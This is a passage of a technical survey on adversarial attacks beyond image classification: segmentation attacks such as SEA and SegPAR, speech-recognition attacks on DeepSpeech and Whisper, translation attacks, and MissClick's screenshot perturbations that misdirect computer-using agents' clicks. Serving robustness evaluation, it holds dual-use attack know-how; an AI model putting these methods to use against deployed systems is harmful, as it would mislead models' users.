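PGD can get stuck whichever loss it uses. Croce and colleagues noticed that their attacks sometimes stopped making progress with every loss they tried, although a larger budget eventually brought the model's accuracy to zero. The gradients were therefore informative, but the attack was stuck in a poor part of the allowed region.

Their remedy is to start with a larger budget than intended and shrink it in stages. The first 90 of 300 steps use twice the intended budget, the next 90 use 1.5 times, and the last 120 use the intended budget. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack reduces any pixel change that exceeds the new limit to that limit. With an intended budget of 8/255, a pixel that the first stage changed by 14/255 starts the second stage with a change of 12/255 and the third with a change of no more than 8/255.

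Croce and colleagues combined this schedule with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On a robust model, the combination did more damage in almost every case than 300 steps at a constant budget or three restarts of 100 steps each. The advantage was largest at 12/255.

### A bound on mIoU

The losses so far target pixel accuracy, which counts every pixel equally. mIoU is harder to attack because it has no separate value for each image. Croce and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that can be split by image and pixel.

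Take the counts TP, FP and FN for one class over the whole test set, and let N = TP + FN be the number of pixels that truly belong to the class. Leaving FP out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger:

IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP/(TP + FN) = TP/N

The right side is the share of the class's pixels that the model labels correctly. Averaging both sides over the K classes gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) · (sum over classes of TP/N)

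The average on the right is class-balanced accuracy. Each correct pixel adds 1/(K·N) to it, regardless of the other pixels or images. The attacker can therefore lower it one image at a time, weighting each pixel by its class's 1/N. Multiplying masked cross-entropy by this weight gives the balanced masked loss. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training images so that the attack uses no information from the test set.

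Pushing this upper bound down forces mIoU down, which gives the attacker the lower bound on the task loss that plain cross-entropy lacks. The guarantee applies to the class-balanced accuracy that the attack achieves, not to the value of the balanced masked loss, which is still a surrogate.

The bound also distorts the relative weights of pixels from different classes. In the earlier map, the model correctly labels 6 of the 10 pedestrian pixels and 88 of the 90 road pixels. The class accuracies are 0.60 and 0.98, so the bound is 0.79, while the mIoU is 0.72. One more missed pedestrian pixel lowers the bound by 0.050, and one more missed road pixel lowers it by 0.006, a ratio of nine to one. The same errors lower the mIoU by 0.047 and 0.025, a ratio of less than two to one. The bound underweights the road pixel because labelling it as pedestrian also adds to the pedestrian class's FP, which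 the bound omits.

### Choosing among attacks

Different losses work best on different images, so an evaluator can run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each image. This gives the exact worst case over those attacks for pixel accuracy, but it may not for mIoU, because the attack chosen for each image changes both the numerator and the denominator of a ratio pooled over the test set.

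Suppose there is one class, and on one image attack P leaves 2 correct pixels out of a union of 10, while attack Q leaves 3 out of 20. Q is the better attack on that image because it gives an IoU of 0.15, compared with 0.20 for P. But if the other images together have no correct pixels and a union of 100, P is better overall, because the pooled IoU is 2/110 = 0.018 with P and 3/120 = 0.025 with Q.

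With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs labelled with 20 object classes and a background class, there are 3¹⁴⁴⁹ ways to choose. Croce and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

1. Give every image the single attack that leaves the lowest mIoU on the test set.
2. Go through the images in random order, and switch an image to another attack if this lowers the mIoU of the whole set.
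3. Repeat until a full round brings no improvement.

The search usually takes five to ten rounds and very little compute, because it needs only the pixel counts for each image and attack. It can stop at a combination that no single switch improves, even though a better one exists, so the true worst case may be lower than the reported value.

### What the ensemble achieves

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs once with each of the Jensen-Shannon, masked and balanced masked losses, then applies this selection. The table gives results for an adversarially trained model on Pascal VOC. Each entry lists the remaining pixel accuracy and mIoU, in that order, in percent. Without an attack, the model has 92.7% pixel accuracy and 75.9% mIoU.

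| Attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| SEA | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

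At 12/255, an evaluator using CosPGD would report an mIoU of 26.4%, nearly five times the 5.5% that remains under SEA. At 4/255, the budget for which Croce and colleagues trained the model, the choice of attack hardly matters, and SegPGD lowers mIoU by 0.1 points more than SEA. The results also fit their expectation about the mask, since the Jensen-Shannon loss lowers accuracy more than masked cross-entropy at 4/255 and much less at 12/255.

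The attacks using the two masked losses have the same optimiser and number of steps and differ only in the weight 1/N, so comparing them tests whether an attacker gains by targeting the metric itself. At 8/255 and 12/255, adding the weight leaves pixel accuracy higher but mIoU lower, as the bound suggests. At 4/255 on this model, it weakens the attack on both metrics. The balanced loss left the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and budget that Croce and colleagues tested.

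The comparison with the older attacks is less controlled. SEA takes 900 steps, while SegPGD and CosPGD take 300 each. The extra computation explains little of the difference at 12/255, since the balanced loss alone reaches 6.7% in 300 steps. But Croce and colleagues had to reimplement both older attacks and ran them with ordinary PGD, so the table compares optimisers as well as losses. They also tuned the older attacks' step size at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated it to 12/255, where the difference is largest.

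SEA also outperformed ALMA prox, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation needed to make a model misclassify 99% of an image's pixels. On 160 images and an adversarially trained model, ALMA prox failed to reach that threshold for 77% of the images with perturbations of up to 32/255. The masked loss reached it for all of them in fewer steps.

### The DDC-AT defence

DDC-AT is a form of adversarial training for segmentation that Xu, Zhao and Jia published in 2021. It trains on batches that are half clean and half adversarial, and uses extra branches in the network. The resulting models keep almost all of their accuracy on ordinary images, which is unusual for adversarial training.

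A DDC-AT model for Pascal VOC had a clean mIoU of 76.0%. SEA reduced it to 0.1% at a budget of 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255, SegPGD to 2.2% and 1.3%, and CosPGD to 3.9% and 3.2%. Croce and colleagues stress that SegPGD still indicated some robustness at 2/255, but SEA lowered the mIoU by only 2.1 points more. Any of the three attacks would have been enough to reject the defence, and Gu and colleagues had already rejected it at 8/255 with SegPGD.

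Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA, unlike AutoAttack, doesn't include a black-box attack. It can therefore overestimate the robustness of defences that rely on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker. They argue that this is seldom a problem for adversarially trained models. As a check, they generated perturbations of 12/255 using other models and applied them to one of their robust models on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes. These perturbations lowered the model's mIoU from 28.7% to 27.8% or 19.9%, depending on the model used to generate them, while SEA lowered it to 1.1%. If gradient masking had blocked SEA, the perturbations from other models might have lowered mIoU more than SEA did.

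### Larger attack sets and small objects

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity ran ten attacks on 22 robust models with a budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. The attacks included an earlier version of SEA with four losses, ALMA prox and two of their own. In the main paper's results, no model trained on batches in which half the images were clean kept more than 0.51% of its pixel accuracy. These models include DDC-AT and the researchers' own copies of a defence trained with SegPGD.

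No attack dominated. On Cityscapes, the strongest single attack on one robust model left an average mIoU per image of 17.2%, and the whole set left 15.9%. The best loss also changed from model to model, as two robust versions of the same architecture illustrate:

| Attack | Model trained on PGD examples | Model trained on SegPGD examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy with the Adam optimiser | 20.7% | 23.1% |
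| Jensen-Shannon, from SEA | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy, from SEA | 18.1% | 26.2% |
| All ten attacks | 15.9% | 21.8% |

On the second model, plain cross-entropy was the strongest of the ten, even though it gives too much weight to pixels that are already misclassified. Adam adapts the step for each input pixel, and the choice of optimiser can evidently matter more than the choice of loss. The argument against cross-entropy is a good reason to try other losses, but not to leave cross-entropy out of an evaluation.

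Halmosi and colleagues also found that the usual way of computing mIoU, which pools pixels across all images, hides damage to small objects. A large bird that survives an attack in one image outweighs a small bird that the attack deletes in another, whereas averaging per-image scores counts the two equally.

The robust models of Croce and colleagues show this pattern. On clean images from the Pascal VOC validation set, the smaller model has an mIoU of about 72% when pooled over the whole set and 74% when averaged over images. Under the ten attacks, the pooled figure falls to 32.8% and the average to 13.2%. In the predicted maps, the attacks removed small birds entirely but left much of a large one. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the training protects large objects at the expense of small ones.

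Background pixels can also make a model look more robust than it is, because they make up 74% of the pixels in the Pascal VOC validation set. Under attack, one network trained entirely on SegPGD examples classified 46.2% of all pixels correctly, but only 9.1% of object pixels.

Averaging the metric over images also makes the attacker's problem easier. Each image then contributes a separate term, so the worst attack on each image gives the worst total, and the attacker doesn't need a greedy search.

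### Transfer to other models

The attacks above need the gradients of the model they target. An attacker without access to them can compute perturbations on their own model, called a surrogate, and rely on those perturbations transferring to the target. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) tested this on Cityscapes with a budget of 8/255. PGD on a PSPNet, a common segmentation network, reduced that network's own mIoU from 77.9% to 3.4%. With the same perturbations, mIoU was 5.1% on a different architecture with the same backbone (the part that extracts features), but 24.2% on a PSPNet with a larger backbone.

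Cai and colleagues attacked several surrogate models at once by minimising or maximising a weighted sum of their losses. With six surrogates, the attack reduced the larger PSPNet's score to 4.9%. They then used up to 20 queries to the target model to adjust the weights, changing one at a time and keeping the value that worked best, which reduced the score to 1.6%.

Queries helped even more in targeted attacks, where the aim was to relabel the largest region in an image, such as the road, as an unlikely class. On the larger PSPNet, the share of the region's pixels that took the chosen label rose from 10.2% with one surrogate and no queries to 69.1% with five surrogates and 20 queries.

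Park, Park and Shin (2025) found in *FSPGD* that losses designed for segmentation do little to help attacks transfer to other networks. They made perturbations for Pascal VOC images on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, using a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. They then tested the perturbations on two networks with the larger ResNet-101 backbone. The table gives the mIoU remaining after the attack, in percent.

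| Attack | Source model | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 78.4 | 82.9 |
| PGD | 7.7 | 54.7 | 59.4 |
| SegPGD | 5.4 | 54.1 | 59.0 |
| CosPGD | 1.8 | 56.6 | 64.4 |
| DI-FGSM | 6.4 | 32.0 | 35.3 |
| FSPGD | 3.4 | 22.2 | 16.8 |

CosPGD did the most damage to the source model and the least to the other two. DI-FGSM, an older classifier attack that randomly resizes the image at each step, transferred much better than either segmentation attack. CosPGD was stronger than SegPGD on the source model here, but Croce and colleagues found the reverse, so their ranking seems to depend on the implementation and the number of steps.

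FSPGD works on a feature map from the middle of the surrogate and uses neither the labels nor any loss on the output. The feature map describes each location in the image by a list of numbers. Networks tend to give two separate cars nearly identical features, and Park and colleagues think that conventional attacks then repeat the same perturbation on both, making the perturbation less likely to work on another model.

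Their objective has two terms. The internal term lowers the similarity between locations whose features had a cosine similarity above 0.5 in the clean image. The external term moves the features at each location away from their clean values. The weight shifts steadily from the internal term to the external term during the attack. In their tests, the internal term was weak by itself, and a fixed equal mixture did no better than the external term alone.

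Transfer attacks are a poor test of a model's white-box robustness and can make a weak defence look effective. Park and colleagues' strongest transfer attack on a DDC-AT PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced its mIoU from 74.0% to 66.1% at a budget of 8/255. At the same budget, SEA reduced the mIoU of a model of the same kind to zero.

### SegPAR and the share of changed pixels

Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, consider an attacker who can see only the predicted class map and may change only a few pixels, by any amount. They evaluate the attack by mIoU but optimise a different quantity, the share of pixels whose predicted label changes:

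(number of pixels where the prediction for x + δ differs from the prediction for x) / (number of pixels)

Their reason is that mIoU is hard to optimise through queries because it is not smooth and depends on whole sets of pixels. Their attacker also can't calculate mIoU without the correct labels, which the researchers keep for the final evaluation, but it can always compare two predictions.

The substitute counts a change from a wrong label to the right one as a success, although such a change raises mIoU. These changes are rare for an accurate model. A more serious mismatch is that the substitute weights all pixels equally, so an attack could score well by changing the labels of mostly road pixels and leaving those of pedestrians unchanged.

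SegPAR counteracts this by dividing the image into regions according to the classes in the first prediction. A small neural network, trained by trial and error during the attack, chooses which pixels to change in each region and sets each of their colour channels to its minimum or maximum. Each region has its own reward, proportional to the number of newly changed labels divided by the number of altered pixels. Song and colleagues aim to alter about 5% of each region. If the number of altered pixels is proportional to the region's area, the average reward behaves much like class-balanced accuracy, the quantity in the bound on mIoU.

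SegPAR's reward also accounts for pixels that return to their original class. RFPAR, the earlier attack that SegPAR builds on, compares each new prediction with the previous one, while SegPAR compares it with the first. Suppose a step changes 100 labels for the first time, returns 60 to their original class and moves 20 from one wrong class to another. RFPAR counts 100 + 60 + 20 = 180 changes, while SegPAR counts a net 100 − 60 = 40.

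Song and colleagues tested the attack on 100 images from each of three datasets, with at most 1,000 queries per image. On Cityscapes, SegPAR reduced a PSPNet's mIoU from 79.3% to 5.7% by altering 3.5% of the pixels, whereas RFPAR reduced it to 15.3% by altering 4.6%. The mIoU of SETR, a transformer-based model, fell only from 78.0% to 48.1%. The new reward did not always help. Adding it to RFPAR without dividing the image into regions weakened the attack on Cityscapes, leaving a DeepLabv3 network with an mIoU of 21.0% instead of 17.6%. Song and colleagues suggest that rewards become too rare when the attack searches a large image as a whole.

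SegPAR reduced the mIoU of a DDC-AT PSPNet on Pascal VOC from 83.5% to 38.2%, and RFPAR reduced it to 57.8%. Both attacks alter only a few pixels, but conspicuously, so these figures are not comparable with those for a budget of 8/255. Even so, an attacker who sees only labels can substantially lower the mIoU of this defended model, though by far less than the white-box attacks that reduced it to zero.

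## Speech, translation and other sequence outputs

When a model generates a sentence, one wrong word can change every word after it, unlike in segmentation, where the decoder picks each pixel's label from that pixel's scores alone. An attacker who shifts the probabilities of single words or characters therefore also has to anticipate how the decoder will turn those probabilities into a whole output.

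### From token probabilities to the judged output

Sequence models work with tokens, which can be characters, parts of words or whole words. For a recogniser trained with CTC, greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each slice of audio. Beam search keeps several candidate texts, adds up the probabilities of each text's alignments (also called CTC paths), and returns the most likely text it has found.

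The widely used speech recogniser Whisper and most translation systems are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time, with probabilities that depend on the tokens already generated. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step until the model produces an end marker. In some applications, a program then parses the finished text, for example into a number, and acts on the result.

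Choosing a token is a discrete step, so no gradient passes back through it. Attackers get around this with teacher forcing, a training technique in which the model predicts each token of a fixed reference answer given the reference tokens before it. The predicted probabilities are differentiable with respect to the input. A targeted attack uses the attacker's chosen answer as the reference and raises its probability, while an untargeted attack uses the correct answer and lowers its probability.

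The model may never follow the path that the attacker optimised. Suppose the target is "open the door", and the attack has reached these probabilities:

| Words so far | Likeliest next words |
|---|---|
| (none) | close 0.55, open 0.45 |
| open | the 0.99 |
| open the | door 0.95 |
| close | the 0.99 |
| close the | window 0.60, door 0.40 |

The attack fails against greedy decoding, which starts with "close" and returns "close the window". It seems nearly finished under teacher forcing, which involves only the first three rows, because the target word ranks first in two of them and a close second in the other. The same perturbation would succeed against beam search with two candidates, because the target "open the door" has a total probability of 0.42 and "close the window" only 0.33.

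Untargeted attacks have a related problem. After the model's first mistake, the teacher-forced losses at later positions are computed on contexts that no longer occur, so part of the perturbation budget may be wasted. Similarly, when a second model judges a chat model's answers, the likelihood of one fixed reply is only a surrogate for the judge's verdict.

### Fitting an audio attack to its decoder

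CTC models don't need teacher forcing, because the probabilities in one slice do not depend on the characters chosen for earlier slices. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that an attacker can still use less noise by taking the decoder into account. They attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser trained with CTC, and counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly. They were less interested in untargeted attacks, since changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" does little for an attacker.

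The CTC attack described earlier had a mean distortion of −31 dB, measured by comparing the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording. This corresponds to a perturbation whose peak amplitude is about 2.8% of the recording's. Each extra character in the target increased the distortion by about 0.1 dB.

The CTC loss reaches zero only when the target has probability 1, but the decoder returns the target long before that. Suppose the target is "ABCD", the recogniser returns "ABCX", and each letter takes up one slice. A, B and C each have probability 0.8, and in the last slice D has 0.3 and X has 0.6. Raising D to 0.5 and lowering X to 0.4 is enough to make greedy decoding return the target. The CTC loss is then still 1.36, and almost half of it comes from the first three letters. An attacker who keeps minimising it adds noise to make A, B and C more certain, although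 they were already correct.

Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the CTC loss with a sum over slices of

max( highest probability of any other symbol − probability of the target symbol, 0 )

In the example, this loss is 0.3 at first and drops to 0 as soon as D overtakes X. (The formula in the paper has the two terms the other way round, but this version fits the accompanying description.) The loss needs a target symbol for each slice, and trying every alignment would take too long. The attack therefore runs in two steps:

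1. Find an adversarial example with the CTC loss, and record the likeliest symbol in each slice.
2. Keep that alignment fixed, and reduce the perturbation using the new loss, with a separate weight for each symbol so that one difficult character does not force extra noise onto the others.

This lowered the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, or from 2.8% to about 1.3% of the recording's peak. The second step changes the loss, adds the weights and continues from a finished solution, so the new loss may not account for all of the reduction.

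The improvement also makes the attack depend on greedy decoding. Under beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original phrase but did not match the target perfectly. In the earlier example with two slices of audio, the loss for a target of silence would be zero, even though a decoder that adds up the alignment probabilities returns "a".

*Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) reports that DeepSpeech normally uses beam search with 500 candidates, but follows earlier work in testing its attack with greedy decoding. A success rate measured with greedy decoding does not show how often an attack would work against DeepSpeech's usual decoder.

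### Current speech models

Many recent papers still use the training loss for the attack and report the word error rate. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on Whisper with teacher-forced cross-entropy, and on the wav2vec2 and MMS families of recognisers with CTC. They limited the change to any audio sample to about 4.5% of the recording's root-mean-square level. The table gives results for Polish speech.

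| Model | WER without attack | WER under attack | CER without attack | CER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium | 15.3% | 118.1% | 5.9% | 83.2% |
| Whisper Large V3 Turbo | 13.4% | 128.0% | 4.3% | 78.8% |
| wav2vec2 Large | 18.8% | 102.0% | 4.4% | 54.7% |
| MMS 1B | 12.9% | 104.7% | 3.1% | 63.7% |

Substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of words spoken, so a word error rate of 128% means that the attacked Whisper model inserted at least 28 words for every 100 in the correct text. Attacking the training loss was evidently enough to ruin the transcripts of these undefended models. Nafez and colleagues did not test a loss better matched to the word error rate. Such a loss could improve the attack more where the training loss leaves much of the transcript intact, and Houdini's advantage over CTC was largest at the smallest budget.

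An attacker can also cause a high word error rate by changing only the model's decision about when to end its output. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes earlier work in which a short, universal piece of adversarial audio makes Whisper generate its end marker too soon. An empty transcript has a word error rate of 100%. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), one such attack, Muting Whisper, reached 99.52% on undefended Whisper-small, the highest rate among the attacks compared. Against adversarially trained versions of the model, its error rate fell close to the rate on clean audio.

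An empty transcript has the same word error rate as one in which every word is wrong. A user would notice an empty transcript at once but might act on a wrong one, so two attacks with equal error rates can differ greatly in the harm they cause.

The opposite attack suppresses the end marker so that the model keeps talking. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) tests this on speech language models, which answer spoken questions, and measures damage by output length. The main experiments sampled tokens at random, but the attack also worked with greedy decoding, where it succeeded 84% to 86% of the time on three models and produced average outputs of more than 900 tokens. Testing both decoders is a simple way to check that the result does not depend on the choice of decoder.

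Other attacks do not use the text. Many speech language models first pass the audio through a tokeniser, which converts it into vectors and then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, point out that this replacement is constant within each region of the vector space, so it has no useful gradient, just like the step from scores to a transcript. They attack the vectors before the replacement, minimising a loss that sums, over four feature extractors, the cosine similarity between the vectors for the clean and the altered audio.

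They still report the word error rate. On HuBERT, one of the four extractors, the full perturbation raised the rate to 192.8%, while random noise with the same energy gave 9.8%. At half strength the rate was 59.1%, and at three quarters it was 157.7%. The attack had full access to HuBERT, so these figures do not measure transfer.

Zhang and colleagues also counted token changes in S3Tokenizer, another of the four. Their attack changed 99.88% of the tokens, and random noise changed 56.12%. If random noise is as harmless to other recognisers as it was to HuBERT, an attacker could change half of the tokens and barely affect the transcript, so the token error rate would be a poor substitute for the word error rate.

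In black-box attacks, the model used to compute the perturbation can matter more than the loss. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on public models and tested the altered audio on versions they had fine-tuned on new data. The fine-tuned models' average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), four attacks that computed perturbations on CTC models had almost no effect on Whisper-small, whose word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean rate of roughly 4% in all 12 configurations. The fine-tuned models shared their architecture and most of their training with the public models, while Whisper shares neither with the CTC models.

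Researchers still score targeted attacks by exact matches, as Carlini and Wagner did. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) applies this criterion to sound played through a portable speaker and recorded by a laptop. It also reports word and phoneme error rates to show how close the failed attempts came.

### Translation

In translation the input is also discrete, so an attacker cannot alter a word slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel. Changing a word may change the correct translation, so a different output is not necessarily a mistake.

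*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients despite this. A translation model represents each input word by a vector, and the attack changes these vectors. After each gradient step, it replaces every changed vector with that of the nearest word in the vocabulary. A penalty on the size of each word's change leaves most words unchanged, and another keeps the vectors close to real words. Replacing the vectors only once, at the end, failed on all 100 sentences tested in a summarisation task.

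They did not aim at a measure of translation quality. One of their losses tries to change the word at every position of the output:

sum over positions of max( −κ, score of the original word − highest score of any other word )

The constant κ sets how far another word has to lead at a position before the attack stops optimizing that position. Carlini and Wagner's second loss also stops optimizing positions where the attack has already succeeded.

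The other loss is designed to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. For each keyword, it uses the position where the keyword is closest to ranking first. If the keyword trails the leading word by 4.0, 1.2 and 2.5 at three positions, the attack targets the second position. Two keywords could be assigned to the same position, so the loss skips any position that a keyword already occupies. Cheng and colleagues tested both losses on 500 English sentences, averaging 11.5 words, which the model translated into German.

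| Goal | Success rate | Input words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

These rates overstate the damage in two ways. The first goal compares the outputs position by position, so a single word inserted at the start could satisfy it. In one published success, "Wasser" moves from the fourth word of the translation to the fifth. The changes to the input can also be large. To make "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") appear in the translation of a sentence about two men in swim trunks, the attack put the word "dog" into the English sentence, so "Hund" is a correct translation of the altered input. Cheng and colleagues concluded that these models are harder to attack than image classifiers, partly because people can easily spot a changed word.

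Later attacks measure the damage with BLEU, a score for word overlap with a reference translation. BLEU computes the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the output is too short.

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". In the output "the cat sat on the rug", 5/6 of the single words, 4/5 of the two-word runs, 3/4 of the three-word runs and 2/3 of the four-word runs match the reference, which gives a BLEU of 0.76. The output "the cat lay on the mat" also has one wrong word, but every four-word run contains it, so none match and the BLEU is zero. BLEU therefore does not decompose over words, and an attacker cannot use a sum of word-by-word cross-entropies to tell which word is worth changing. Evaluators usually compute BLEU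 over a whole test set, where a few sentences with no matching four-word runs matter less.

Cheng and colleagues also report BLEU scores, but theirs compare the altered input with the original. Their attack on every position scored 0.35, so the input itself had changed a good deal. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the translation loses more than half of its BLEU score. Its attack halved the score on average, while the measured similarity in meaning between the original and altered inputs stayed above 0.85.

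*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) combines damage and input change in one number:

(relative fall in the translation's BLEU) / (1 − character-level BLEU between the altered and original inputs)

If the translation's score falls by half, from 0.40 to 0.20, and the original and altered inputs have a similarity of 0.8, the result is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the attacker had to lower the similarity to 0.5 to cause the same fall, the result would be 1, meaning that the output had deteriorated only in proportion to the input.

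Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, targeted BLEU directly. They trained a small network to predict a translation's BLEU score from the translation model's internal representation of the input. This prediction has a gradient, so an attacker can change the representation to lower the predicted score. They compared this attack, BLEUER, with a gradient attack on the translation model's own loss and with random typing errors. They scored each attack by the similarity between the original and altered inputs minus the similarity between their translations, so a higher score means more damage for the same change to the input.

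| Similarity measure | BLEUER | Gradient attack | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| METEOR (overlap of single words) | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The attack that targeted BLEU did the least damage, even as measured by BLEU. One likely reason is that the predictor was trained on ordinary translations, so its estimates may be wrong for the unusual representations that an attack produces. An attacker could then lower the predicted score without lowering the real one. A differentiable approximation of a task loss is useful only if it stays accurate as the attack changes its inputs. Burnyshev and colleagues' predictor had no such guarantee, unlike the bound on mIoU used to attack segmentation models, which holds for every input.

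The typing errors were effective because they break words into fragments that were rare in the model's training data. However, they are easy to notice, as in "arCs egt myna".

### Screen coordinates

Some models that operate a computer take a screenshot as input and generate click coordinates as text, one digit at a time. A program then parses the digits and clicks. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two such models, UGround and OS-Atlas, by altering the screenshot. UGround generates the x and y coordinates of a point, while OS-Atlas generates the four coordinates of a box, and the click goes to its centre. Both use a scale from 0 to 1000.

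An untargeted attack succeeds if the click lands outside the correct button, and a targeted attack succeeds if it lands inside another element the attacker chose. The obvious surrogate is the token loss, which is the teacher-forced cross-entropy of the whole answer. This loss does not account for the place value of the coordinate digits.

Suppose a button extends from 490 to 535 horizontally, and the model correctly writes 512. Changing the last digit moves the click to between 510 and 519, which is still on the button. Changing the first digit moves it by at least 100 and always misses. An attacker who maximises the token loss gains as much from making the 2 improbable as from making the 5 improbable. The loss also does not depend on which digit replaces the correct one, even though replacing the 5 with a 9 moves the click four times as far as replacing it with a 6.

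Ran and Zhao's untargeted attack uses a soft coordinate. It replaces each digit with its average under the model's probabilities and then applies the place values:

soft digit = sum over v from 0 to 9 of v · p(v)

soft coordinate = 100 · (first soft digit) + 10 · (second) + (third)

If the first digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3, its average is 6.2. If the other two digits are certain to be 1 and 2, the soft coordinate is 620 + 10 + 2 = 632. Moving another 0.1 of probability from 5 to 9 in the first digit adds 40 to the coordinate, while moving 0.1 from 2 to 6 in the last digit adds only 0.4. PGD maximises the squared distance between the soft click and the centre of the correct button, so it mainly changes the probabilities of the digits that move the click furthest.

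For a targeted attack, one could try to minimise the distance to the target instead. But an average can match the target digit when that digit has no probability at all. Suppose the target's first digit is 5, and the model gives probabilities of 0.48 to 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The average is

0.48 × 1 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.36 × 9 = 0.48 + 1.28 + 3.24 = 5

The loss treats this digit as perfect, but the decoder picks 1, and the click lands about 400 units from the target.

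A matching average is poor evidence of the intended digit, but this is less of a problem for an untargeted attack, which needs only a wrong digit. If the correct digit is 5 and the attack pushes the average below 2, some other digit must be more likely than 5. A large shift in the average is therefore good evidence of a wrong digit.

Ran and Zhao's targeted attack goes back to cross-entropy but applies it only to the digits, weighting each digit by its place value. In a three-digit number, the first digit gets 90% of the weight, the second 9% and the third 1%. Ran and Zhao compared four losses on ScreenSpot-v2, a set of 1,272 tasks on desktop, web and mobile screens, using only tasks that the model solved without an attack. Every attack had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran for 100 steps. The table gives the success rates.

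| Loss | Untargeted, OS-Atlas | Untargeted, UGround | Targeted, OS-Atlas | Targeted, UGround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token loss | 37.9% | 27.1% | 13.1% | 15.6% |
| Cross-entropy on digits only | 43.9% | 27.0% | 35.2% | 50.7% |
| The same, weighted by place value | 62.7% | 53.9% | 44.9% | 62.7% |
| Soft-coordinate distance | 75.1% | 72.9% | 15.7% | 27.6% |

Untargeted attacks using the soft coordinate succeeded about twice as often as those using the token loss on OS-Atlas, and 2.7 times as often on UGround. In targeted attacks, the soft coordinate was only slightly better than the token loss on OS-Atlas and far worse than the weighted digits on both models. The optimiser, budget and tasks were the same throughout, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss. Almost all outputs were valid coordinates, so the successes were misclicks rather than garbled text.

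Place value explains only part of the gain. In the targeted attacks, restricting the loss to the digits added 22 percentage points on OS-Atlas and 35 on UGround, and the weights then added another 10 and 12. OS-Atlas also repeats the instruction in its answer, so the token loss spreads over many words that don't affect the click. But UGround's answer contains little except digits, and Ran and Zhao don't explain why leaving out the rest helps so much there.

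The token loss also did worse than an attack that ignores the output and maximises the change in the model's internal representation of the screenshot. That attack had an untargeted success rate of 58.5% on OS-Atlas and 42.2% on UGround. An evaluator who tried only the token loss would have found UGround safe on almost three quarters of the tasks, but it is safe on only about a quarter under the soft coordinate attack. A larger perturbation budget would not have corrected this. In a targeted test on smaller sets of tasks, the weighted digits at 4/255 succeeded in 24.9% of cases on OS-Atlas and 34.7% on UGround, compared with 13.8% and 17.2% for the token loss at 16/255.

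All four losses rely on teacher forcing, which feeds the model the target answer. To measure how misleading this is for the weighted digit loss, Ran and Zhao compared how often the target hundreds digit ranked first under teacher forcing with how often the model produced that digit on its own.

| Model | With teacher forcing | In the generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | 96.1% | 58.0% |
| UGround | 90.0% | 76.6% |

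The gap is wider on OS-Atlas, possibly because it writes four numbers instead of two, giving it more chances to leave the reference path early. On that model, failed attacks looked almost as good as successful ones during optimisation. The median distance between the soft click and the target, on a normalised scale, was 0.019 for failures and 0.008 for successes, but in the generated answers the failures missed by a median of 0.494. An attacker therefore can't judge success from the loss and has to run the decoder to check.

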